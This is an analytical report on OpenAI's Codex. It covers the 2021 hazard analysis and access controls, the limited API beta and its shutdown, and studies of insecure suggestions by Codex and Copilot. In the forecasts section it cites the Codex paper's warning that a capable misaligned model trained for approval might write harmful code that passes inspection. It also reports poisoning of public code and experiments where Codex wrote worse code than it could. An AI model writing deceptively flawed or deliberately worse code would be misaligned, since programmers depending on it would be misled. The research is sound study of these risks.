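OpenAI also discussed possible misuse with professional threat analysts and monitored online forums for signs that criminals were using language models to write code. It found enthusiasm for automating programming, centred on freely available models, but no mention of using language models to develop malware. A developer that restricts access to its own model does not limit the use of models that anyone can download.

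Chen and colleagues report these findings mostly as conclusions, without saying how many attempts they made or what would count as a "material" difference. They also describe no experiment comparing people's work on the same task with and without Codex, which would have tested more directly how much it helped. The conclusions are plausible for a model that struggled to follow a few instructions in a row, but readers can't tell how close Codex came to being useful.

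### What OpenAI expected from stronger models

Chen and colleagues did not expect their reassuring findings to last. They predicted that sufficiently capable models would "excel" at finding vulnerabilities that depend on a program's purpose, a kind that static analysis tends to miss. They also expected more powerful models to lead to further advances in malware development, and called for continued testing and research into controls.

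OpenAI's hazard analysis warned that request limits and monitoring might become relatively less effective as models improved. Attackers might also plant harmful examples in public code for future models to learn from, and this risk could grow as models became more capable and attracted more attention.

Chen and colleagues also expected misalignment to become a more serious problem. Users can often find a weak model's mistakes by inspecting its code. But the researchers wrote that a much more capable model trained to win users' approval might, if misaligned, produce harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection.

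As a possible benefit, they also suggested that developers might be able to train future models to write more secure code than the average programmer, but called this "far from certain". The forecasts gave OpenAI a reason to keep testing, but none included a date or specified how capable a model would have to be, so OpenAI could not use them to predict when the 2021 conclusions would stop being true.

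### The recommended controls

Both papers recommend controls for developers of code models. The table lists the main ones and the problems they were meant to address.

| Control | What the developer does | Problem it was meant to address |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Caps the number of requests in a given time and the number of outputs per request | Malicious use, and hazards not yet under control |
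| User review | Decides who may use the model and for what purposes | Malicious use, and use in high-stakes fields for which the model is unsuitable |
| Monitoring | Watches for unusual activity and learns how people use the model | Malicious use, and hazards that appear only in practice |
| Output filtering | Checks the model's output and blocks unacceptable parts before the user sees them | Offensive text and insecure code |
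| Interface design | Marks generated code and adds delays between requests | Over-reliance |
| Documentation | States the model's limits and the expertise that users need | Over-reliance and use in unsuitable settings |

Khlaaf and colleagues saw rate limits as a main tool until a developer is confident that it has dealt with the hazards, even though the limits also hold back honest customers. To recognise suspicious activity, the developer first has to measure how much people normally use the model. Rate limits, user review and monitoring all suit structured access, which OpenAI used for its limited beta.

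The hazard analysis included some specific proposals for the model's output. If a user types "f" in a gender field, the model shouldn't complete it to "female", but it could reasonably do so after "fem". The developer could also run code analysis tools on each suggestion and withhold any that appeared unsafe. But formal verification, a stronger technique that uses mathematical proof to check how a program behaves, was not practical for Codex's main languages, so the developer would have to rely on simpler checks for much of the code that Codex was best at writing.

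Other controls that would take longer or need more research included removing code libraries that make attacks easier from the training data, building classifiers that recognise malicious requests, and training models to ask about unclear instructions. Khlaaf and colleagues did not rank the controls, because the right choice depends on the product and the model's abilities. They also warned that the easiest controls to introduce may not address the most serious risks.

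### Weaknesses of the analysis

The probabilities in the ratings were largely judgements. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not always have enough data to calculate them, since systems like Codex were new. The experiment with faulty examples showed that Codex writes more bugs when the examples contain bugs, but not how often programmers would accept the faulty code or how often it would harm anyone.

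In its standard, the Department of Defense warns against assessing software by severity and probability alone, because the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and can't be derived from past data. The department instead considers severity together with how much control the software has over equipment. On a similar scale of control for code models, a tool whose suggestions a person must accept would rank below an agent that runs its own commands.

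In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised such tables in general, calling likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". People tend to judge an event improbable when they can't easily think of how it would happen. The official assessment of the Black Hawk helicopter, for example, described the loss of certain flight displays as catastrophic but improbable. Leveson's team used a different method, which examines how people, software and equipment interact, and found realistic ways the displays could be lost.

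Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, but the objection applies to Codex too. It is stronger for faulty code than for the weapons hazard, where tests of the model's abilities supported the low probability. The outcome of faulty code depends on what millions of lines of existing code contain and how carefully people check additions to them.

Khlaaf, the method's lead author, also criticised it later, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf called the six sources of hazard "too general" to help people find hazards systematically, and found it unclear how to apply the method to many different uses. Engineers assess a self-driving car for stated conditions, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general model has no such stated conditions. Khlaaf proposed assessing each intended use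 separately, while keeping the severity categories from the Codex work. A developer would then rate the same faulty suggestion differently in a hospital's software and in a hobbyist's game.

Developers still use versions of the method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 based on their likelihood, their severity and how easily people can detect them. Adding detectability is useful for code models because a bug that looks like correct code is more dangerous than one that stops the program. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

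Another weakness is that OpenAI assessed its own product. It tested the model, chose the ratings and left the decision on undesirable risks to its own management, which had a commercial interest in releasing Codex. The military standard requires more independence in that decision. It classes a 2C risk as "serious", and a representative of the people exposed to the risk must formally agree before anyone accepts it. OpenAI's table included no such role for users. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended that people from safety, policy, security, engineering and law carry out the assessment together, but they published the ratings of only three hazards, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

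The ratings after controls are also the least certain part of the analysis. The military standard requires engineers to confirm, by testing or other means, that a control works. For faulty code, Khlaaf and colleagues planned to have testers try to provoke failures and people evaluate the output, but they report no results. They wrote that the controls would reduce even the highest risks, but that the size of the reduction was "still an open question". The improvement from 2B to 2C was therefore a prediction. It matters because 2B meant that OpenAI should stop operations, while 2C allowed its management to go ahead.

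## The limited beta of 2021 to 2023 and the reasons for it

On 10 August 2021, five weeks after publishing the paper, OpenAI opened an improved version of Codex to selected applicants through its API. The beta lasted until March 2023, when OpenAI ended it with three days' notice. OpenAI had already restricted access to two general language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it reused much of that approach for Codex.

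### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs in many styles. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the model, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI published a version about 8% of the size and withheld the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, and mainly hoped to gain time for discussion.

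In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the purpose as leaving time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research and published one with 345 million parameters, partly because many other groups could already train a model that good. In August it released a version half the size of the full model. By then, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company had found no attempts at malicious use and several helpful applications, including code completion. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November.

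During the delay, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version 6.72, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was fairly weak reassurance about a model people could download, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

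In June 2020, OpenAI let approved applicants use GPT-3 through an API but kept the weights on its own servers. It gave three reasons for not publishing them: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse (OpenAI, 2020). It began with a private beta because it could not predict everything people would do with the model.

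OpenAI reviewed each application before a customer could launch it, asking who would use it, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered applications especially easy to abuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. By September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020).

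### The terms of the Codex beta

Most programmers first used Codex through Copilot. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot to a limited number of users on 29 June. The API beta, which opened six weeks later, let developers send their own prompts to Codex and build products with its output.

Applicants joined a waiting list by filling in a form with their name, email address, GitHub profile and details of what they wanted to build, according to ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool*. OpenAI said on its developer forum that it wanted promising uses within its guidelines, and people likely to explore the model in "broad, novel, and safe ways". It also considered whether an applicant would be an effective tester and "a positive member of a diverse community". It did not explain how it weighed these criteria, and it could not tell applicants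 how long they would wait.

People admitted to the beta could use two models, davinci-codex and cushman-codex, for free. They could put the generated code in commercial products at their own risk, and OpenAI recommended that they test and review it carefully first. Any application that offered Codex's abilities to other people needed OpenAI's review before launch, even if the company had already approved it for GPT-3. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data, but not Codex. OpenAI gave no reason for this, but it meant that everyone used versions the company had trained itself.

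The rate limit was 600 requests or 150,000 tokens a minute. A request to the larger model could use up to 4,096 tokens, including the prompt and the answer, so at full length the token limit allowed about 36 requests a minute. One person writing a program would hardly ever reach that, but a service with thousands of users or software that sent requests automatically might. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (2021) that the company limited the frequency of requests to prevent automated use that might be malicious.

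### Wider access to GPT-3 and Copilot

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the GPT-3 waiting list for developers in supported countries, but Codex remained in beta. OpenAI (2021) said its progress with safeguards had made the wider access to GPT-3 possible. These safeguards included models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI's updated rules banned attempts to generate malware, such as ransomware, viruses and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

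By May 2022, 70 applications used Codex, according to OpenAI (2022). Replit, a website for writing programs, used it to explain selected code in plain language. Warp, which makes a terminal, used it to turn English descriptions into commands. Large companies could also get Codex through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure moved its OpenAI models from invitation-only access to a limited preview that month.

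On 21 June 2022 GitHub (2022) made Copilot available to all individual developers for $10 a month or $100 a year, and free to verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview in the previous twelve months. In files where they had switched Copilot on, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

Ordinary programmers could therefore get suggestions from Codex long before the API beta ended. The beta restricted only the freedom to send the model any prompt and to build any product on it. This matches the distinction OpenAI had made with GPT-3 between constrained and open-ended applications.

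### Shutdown and partial reversal

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed customers that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists four affected models. In the email, which users copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the company said Codex had been a "free limited beta" since 2021. It recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model that had become good at programming.

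Switching was difficult for some developers. One person in the thread used prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which was more than GPT-3.5 Turbo could take. Others had built products around a model that continues code and had to adapt them to one designed for conversation. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision "a major strategic misstep" because such short notice would make developers doubt they could depend on OpenAI.

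Researchers also objected. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount. Other researchers need the exact model to check such a paper, because if they get a different result with a newer one, they can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ.

OpenAI partly gave way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "didn't realize how much people liked this model" and would keep supporting it for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported. Researchers had to apply for this access too, and *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised the process as opaque because OpenAI did not define who counted as a researcher and offered access only for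 an unspecified "limited period".

The strongest of the four models, code-davinci-002, was still running in June 2023, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) recorded a fifteen-minute failure. OpenAI later set 4 January 2024 as its final shutdown date, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gave existing Azure customers until 14 June 2024. OpenAI has since adopted minimum notice periods, which in 2026 were six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants such as GPT-5.3-Codex. Preview models may still get as little as two weeks' notice, so a customer of a beta like the one in 2021 would have only slightly more protection today.

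### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI wrote on its forum that it wanted to learn how people used Codex, what needed improvement and what the safety concerns were. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was "aiming to scale up as quickly as we can safely".

The admission criteria fit the aim of learning, because OpenAI looked for people who would try new things. If it had cared only about preventing misuse, customers with narrow, predictable uses would have been a better choice. OpenAI also planned to admit more people as it gained confidence in "the quality of the experience", so product quality was one of its own stated reasons for limiting access.

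Neither text specified what would have to happen for the beta to end, such as misuse falling below some rate. OpenAI gave an explanation when it removed GPT-3's waiting list after 17 months. The Codex beta lasted 19 months, until OpenAI discontinued the product. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept Codex restricted because of safety problems or because it had become more interested in other models.

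Calling the model a beta also gave OpenAI more freedom to withdraw it. When users complained about the shutdown, company spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex, unlike the company's widely available models, had been free and in a limited beta "with heavy rate limits from the get go", according to The Decoder. His reply is a fair point about what customers could expect, but it has nothing to do with safety.

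### What the hazard analysis supports

OpenAI's hazard analysis gave the company more reason to be cautious about faulty code than about malware. The team rated faulty suggestions an undesirable risk even after controls, but found in tests that Codex gave malware authors little help. On that evidence alone, the danger of malware would hardly have justified a waiting list.

There was still some reason to be careful about malicious use. The team could test only the uses it thought of, and the published results came from earlier versions of Codex than the one in the beta. OpenAI could reasonably want to watch a few thousand customers before admitting everyone, even if it expected to find little. (It has not published the number of people it admitted.)

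A waiting list does little about faulty code. The review before launch did more, since it let OpenAI turn down applications in which a mistake could hurt someone. But more than a million programmers could use the Copilot preview, which weakens the argument that over-reliance was dangerous enough to justify keeping people out of the API.

The best explanation is that the two products carried different risks. Copilot showed each suggestion to a programmer, who could read it and reject it. OpenAI promoted the API as a way to control other software with English commands, which Codex would carry out "on the user's behalf". Users of such software might be unable to read the code or might never see it. OpenAI did not make this argument publicly, but it would explain why the company reviewed API applications one by one.

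### Computing costs, commercial advantage and copyright

Computing costs probably played a part. OpenAI had described the GPT-3 models as very expensive to run, and it gave beta users free access to Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, so it had to ration use somehow. The timing fits too, as OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3, which it sold, well before it did anything similar for Codex. Willison thought the lack of revenue also contributed to the shutdown. However, OpenAI never cited computing costs as a reason for the beta or published figures for them, and it would have needed rate limits for safety as well.

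Microsoft had a commercial interest in Codex because it owned GitHub, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and held an exclusive licence to GPT-3. On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's new Codex neural network writes software in response to text prompts* (2021) suggested that a Codex service on Azure could bring Microsoft significant revenue. Commercial interest is a good explanation for keeping the weights private, and commercial income was the first of the three reasons OpenAI had given for doing so with GPT-3. It explains the waiting list less well, because a company that wants revenue from an API would normally admit more customers and charge them.

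There is no direct evidence that OpenAI also restricted the API to protect Copilot from competitors. It admitted other companies that made programming tools, including Replit and Warp, and then advertised their products on its website. This doesn't rule out the motive, since OpenAI has not published a list of the applicants it rejected.

Codex raised a copyright problem because it learned from public code, and many open-source licences require people who copy code to credit its author. The encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (language model)* describes the model reproducing a well-known routine for calculating inverse square roots, including its comments and an incorrect copyright notice. OpenAI maintained that such copying was rare, citing a study in which fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched the training data. It considered training on public code to be fair use, an exception in American copyright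 law. Others have compared the dispute to a case about Google Books, in which judges ruled that showing short extracts from millions of scanned books was fair use.

In November 2022 Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, sued Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot reproduced developers' code without attribution, in violation of open-source licences. Four months later, Analytics India Magazine described the end of the Codex API as an attempt to avoid further legal trouble.

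That explanation fits the facts poorly. The lawsuit was about Copilot, which stayed on sale, and OpenAI kept running code-davinci-002 for researchers. The lawsuit also cannot explain why the beta was limited from the start, because Butterick filed it 15 months after the beta began. OpenAI may have worried about copyright earlier, but a waiting list would have done little to protect the company while Copilot was producing code for a million people.

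### What the company learned

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. Its rules and detection systems had focused on risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people who used GPT-3 to act out racist fantasies.

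OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long, misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that limits on output had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. It also admitted it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

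These mistakes are the best evidence for starting with a small group. OpenAI's predictions were partly wrong, but it could correct its rules because the model was still on its own servers. The evidence for Codex is much weaker. All the examples of actual misuse involve GPT-3, and OpenAI didn't say how many people had tried to write malware with Codex or how many had succeeded. It had also ended GPT-3's waiting list by then, so readers can't tell how many of the lessons came from the restricted period.

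OpenAI concluded that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but gave no data to support the comparison. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Such statistics could have shown whether a waiting list catches people whom monitoring and account bans would miss.

### Objections to restricted release

Some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual release was well intended but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The digital rights group EFF warned that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes AI research, and that somebody had to create them. The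 publicity objection is less convincing for Codex, because OpenAI had published its reassuring test results a month before the beta.

A more serious objection is that restricted release makes outside research harder. Vanya Cohen, who had built a copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Many researchers did get access to Codex, as the number of papers shows. But they could not examine or keep the model itself, and the shutdown showed how much their work depended on one company's decisions.

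In March 2023 jkronand (2023) complained on Twitter about spending a lot of time on a tutorial that relied on code-davinci-002, a model nearly everyone in that line of research had used. One person replied that academics should use open-source models instead. Another pointed out that researchers can put too much effort into studying one model while the field moves on. Both replies are sensible advice for planning a project, but they don't help someone who wants to know how safe a closed product is, since that requires access to it.

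People also objected that OpenAI acted as gatekeeper. The company alone decided who would make a good tester, using criteria as vague as being a positive member of a community. It defended the GPT-3 API by arguing that publishing such large models would mainly benefit the big companies that could afford to run them, while an API also served small ones. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the weights, but it does not justify a waiting list. OpenAI kept one out of caution, preferring to widen access step by step. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the GPT-2 decision on similar grounds, arguing that developers have to consider how people might misuse what they release.

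The value of that caution depends on whether people can get a similar model elsewhere. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release of GPT-2 was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but she thought it might set a helpful precedent.

### Code models that anyone could download

Codex had an open-weight equivalent within eight months. In March 2022, the software company Salesforce released CodeGen, a family of code models with up to 16 billion parameters. Given one attempt per problem, the best one solved about 29% of HumanEval, the same as the largest Codex model in OpenAI's paper. Salesforce's researchers wanted to make such models more widely available because few groups could afford to train their own.

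After CodeGen was released, someone whom OpenAI had turned away from the Codex beta could download a model about as good as the one in the 2021 hazard analysis, if they had the hardware to run it. OpenAI could still withhold its newer and better versions from that person and monitor the customers it admitted, but it could no longer keep the abilities it had assessed in 2021 away from a determined attacker.

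Two better-known models arrived after OpenAI had closed the beta. BigCode, a research project led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released StarCoder in May 2023. BigCode's main concern was openness about training data, which was also the subject of the Copilot lawsuit. It trained the model on code with permissive licences, published the data and let programmers ask to have their code removed. StarCoder's licence forbids using the model to create malware, though BigCode can't check whether users comply.

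Meta released Code Llama in August 2023, arguing that open release is good for innovation and safety because outsiders can find a model's flaws and help fix them. Before the release, Meta asked Code Llama to write malicious code and judged its answers safer than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recommended in place of Codex. The test did not cover versions that other people might later produce by training the model further.

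## Insecure suggestions: the studies of 2021 to 2023

Restricting access did little to stop Codex and Copilot from suggesting insecure code. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers measured how often the models did this and whether people who used them wrote less secure programs. The results apply only to the models of that period.

### Why a model continues flaws

Codex's training did not reward secure code. In NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans—bugs and all*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explains that Copilot was trained to produce text that would follow a given prompt, and that the goal "wasn't actually to write good code".

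Copilot also reproduced outdated methods. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, give the example of MD5, a method of scrambling passwords before storing them. Experts once considered it secure but no longer do. Old programs that use it are still on GitHub, so Copilot kept suggesting it.

Flaws in the surrounding code matter too, as in the example of the teacher's gradebook. A file with several mistakes is probably the work of a hurried or inexperienced programmer, whose next function is likely to contain mistakes too. In the training data, then,

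$$P(\text{flaw next} \mid \text{flawed file}) > P(\text{flaw next} \mid \text{clean file})$$

and a model that predicts well will reproduce the difference.

### Codex after buggy examples

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment with buggy examples. Codex wrote worse code after three subtly wrong solutions than after three correct ones, even when a comment told it to write correct code. One function in the examples is supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, so that "hello" becomes "ehllo". The buggy version has one wrong character, which makes it sort the letters of the entire sentence each time it should sort a single word. It still gives the right answer when the input is one word, so a quick check could easily miss the bug.

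The team used 158 HumanEval problems. It drew each set of three examples at random, always excluding the problem Codex had to solve. Codex also performed below its capability when given no examples, so buggy code in the file was not the only cause.

The gap was wider for larger models, as one would expect from models that continue patterns, because a larger model is better at recognizing what kind of file it is in. Chen and colleagues called the failure misalignment. By their more precise definition, a model that writes bad code when users want good code is misaligned only if it can write good code and can tell when users want it and when they don't.

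Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could detect an instruction to write correct code, because they thought a little further training would easily teach it to do so. This is plausible, but they report no such training, so the assumption is untested.

Chen and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, that the buggy examples confused the model because they were so unlike its training data. If so, Codex would be unable to write good code after such a prompt, and the failure would not count as misalignment. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs, such as single-character typos.

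This is a good answer for the individual bugs, but three wrong solutions in a row, each under a clear description of what the function should do, may be less common on GitHub than the bugs themselves. One way to check would be to put three strange but correct examples before each problem, a comparison the paper does not report. If Codex got worse after those too, the strangeness would explain at least part of the decline. Under both explanations, it makes sense for programmers to fix the bugs in a file before asking the model to add to it.

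Chen and colleagues suggested removing buggy code from the training data, or labeling the data by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code. They also suggested training the model further on bug-free code, though they noted that such code is notoriously hard for most people to write.

### The encryption test

The Codex paper also tests for security flaws. Chen and colleagues used five prompts to request RSA keys or AES encryption, two widely used ways of protecting data, and generated about 30,000 samples from models of different sizes. They then removed some that would probably have crashed.

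A sample counted as clearly insecure if it generated an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used AES in ECB mode. Shorter keys are easier to break. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption, and patterns in the original can show through. Cryptographers generally agree that people should avoid both, and a program can check for them automatically.

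Codex used clearly insecure settings in a significant share of the samples. The researchers thought the true rate was probably higher, because security standards tighten over time and the samples that passed could have other faults.

Larger models were not clearly better, even across a tenfold range of sizes. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of misalignment, since larger models should have done better if the problem were only a lack of ability. The evidence is weaker than in the experiment with buggy examples, because the researchers did not ask the same models explicitly for secure settings, which would have shown whether the models could do better on request. Chen and colleagues called for a larger study of the most common vulnerabilities, and Pearce and colleagues published one the next month.

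### Copilot in 89 risky situations

Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. They left out seven, mostly because judging them takes more than a single file. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, which were short, unfinished programs that contained no flaw yet but that an obvious, working completion could make insecure. Some scenarios came from MITRE's own examples and some from the documentation of CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. The researchers invented the rest.

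The researchers asked Copilot, then in its technical preview, for up to 25 suggestions per scenario, and discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile. They checked most of the remaining programs with CodeQL and the rest by hand. They looked only for the weakness that the scenario was about, and did not check whether the program worked as intended.

The study had three parts:

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
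|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 types of weakness, in the languages C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one database task | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs, in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, as were 39% of Copilot's top suggestions. Pearce and colleagues considered the second figure especially important because novices may be more willing to accept the "best" suggestion.

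The share of vulnerable programs depended heavily on the language and the weakness. In the first part of the study, 50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. Copilot did fairly well when a program had to make a visitor's text safe before showing it on a web page, with 19% of its programs vulnerable, but 60% were vulnerable when the program had to keep users from reaching files outside a certain folder.

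The database task concerned SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses. Suppose the sports club's treasurer wants to look up a member by name. A program can build the query by joining pieces of text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The safe form passes the name separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = %s", (name,))
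```

In the joined version, whatever somebody types becomes part of the command. The name O'Brien would break it, because the database would read the apostrophe as the end of the name. An attacker could use the same weakness to change what the command does. In the safe version, `%s` marks where the name belongs, and the database treats whatever is inserted there as a name. Both versions find a member called Smith, so both would pass a simple test.

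Pearce and colleagues made small changes to a prompt for a database function and counted how many of Copilot's programs were vulnerable to SQL injection. The original prompt produced 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. Adding another database function to the prompt lowered the count to 0 of 18 when that function was written safely and raised it to 17 of 18 when it was written unsafely. The experiment with buggy examples showed the same pattern, but this one tested Copilot itself and involved a serious security flaw.

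Most other changes had smaller effects. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" gave 10 vulnerable programs out of 25, compared with 6 for the original prompt. The sample is too small to show that the request did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Naming a well-known Python programmer as the file's author gave 4 out of 25, while naming Pearce gave 11 out of 24. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

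### What the 40% means

Pearce and colleagues found that 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in places chosen so that a particular serious mistake was possible. That rate can't be assumed to hold for everyday work, because much ordinary code, such as a function that adds up a bill, offers no opportunity for such a mistake. *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, a commentary on the study, also warns that the rate in practice might differ because the programs were synthetic test cases.

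Other choices lowered the figure. A program with two kinds of flaw counted as safe if neither was the one being tested. The researchers also gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt when it stopped partway, for example after building an unsafe query but before running it. The 40% is best read as the rate at which Copilot made the specific mistake being tested in situations where that mistake was likely.

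Other ways of counting gave very different results. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found certain weaknesses in about 2% of Copilot's answers to HumanEval problems, which are mostly small exercises with little to attack. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found weaknesses in more than 35% of Copilot snippets from public GitHub projects. That study counted 42 types of weakness, so its figure is not directly comparable either, but it suggests that the problem was not confined to artificial tests.

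Majdinasab and colleagues also repeated the Python part of the original experiment with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5%, by their count of the earlier results, to 27.3%. In a scenario about storing passwords, it fell from 18 out of 20 programs to 0 out of 10, but in one about loading data from an untrusted source, it rose from 5 out of 19 to 17 out of 22.

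Some of the overall change may come from differences in method. The new team used a later version of CodeQL and a stricter way of removing duplicates, which ignored differences in variable names and comments. Copilot had probably improved, but the study can't establish exactly how much.

### The missing human baseline

Pearce and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human programmers, so their study does not show whether Copilot, which wrote vulnerable programs 40% of the time, did better or worse than people would have.

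Figures for existing software tell us little about how often short programs contain vulnerabilities. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, cite an industry report that found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. But a codebase can contain millions of lines, so it is more likely than a short program to contain at least one vulnerability.

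Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human programmers more directly. They collected 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. Each time, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then asked Copilot to continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time and wrote the later fix about 25% of the time. In the remaining cases, its code matched neither. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

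The comparison is lopsided, however, because the study included only places where a person had already made a mistake. The human failure rate was therefore 100%, and almost any other programmer would have looked better. A fair test would also include places where people had written safe code, to see how often Copilot introduced a flaw there. Code that matched neither version might also contain other flaws. The study does show that Copilot did not always repeat the human mistake, even though it was trained on human code.

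### Programmers with and without an assistant

Copilot's users can edit or reject its suggestions, so the security of the finished program depends on them as well as on the model. Two teams therefore gave some people an assistant based on Codex and compared their code with that of people without one.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) analysed the work of 47 people, about two-thirds of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everybody had up to two hours and could search the web. Those with the assistant typed requests into a separate window and copied whatever they wanted to use.

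The researchers used five tasks in the analysis and dropped a sixth because it was too vague. The table gives the share of people in each group whose answer was secure.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
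| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C, where Perry and colleagues considered the results inconclusive. On the signing task, the assistant tended to choose a library with a poor source of random numbers, even though the library's documentation warned that it was insecure. On the database task, it often built the query by joining pieces of text. One participant asked for a function to add the student, received code that did this and copied it into the answer.

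According to the paper's summary, people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The statistical support for this is mixed. Simple comparisons showed significant differences on some tasks, such as in the number of insecure answers to the encryption task. But when the team adjusted for each person's experience and security training, and corrected for multiple comparisons, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task. In the same analysis, the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks were about half as high with the assistant. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the assistant made no difference (*p* = 0.056), just short of the usual 5% standard.

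The paper's database results are also inconsistent. In the text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection, but in the table the second figure is 21%. That group had 14 people, so the two figures correspond to one person and three, and the result is statistically significant only with the lower one. The assistant probably still did some harm on tasks like these, because people who had it did worse on four of the five tasks, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

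Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought their answers were, and on every task those with the assistant were more confident on average. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant, unsure about a detail of a key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". This is direct evidence of the over-reliance that OpenAI had listed as a hazard a year earlier.

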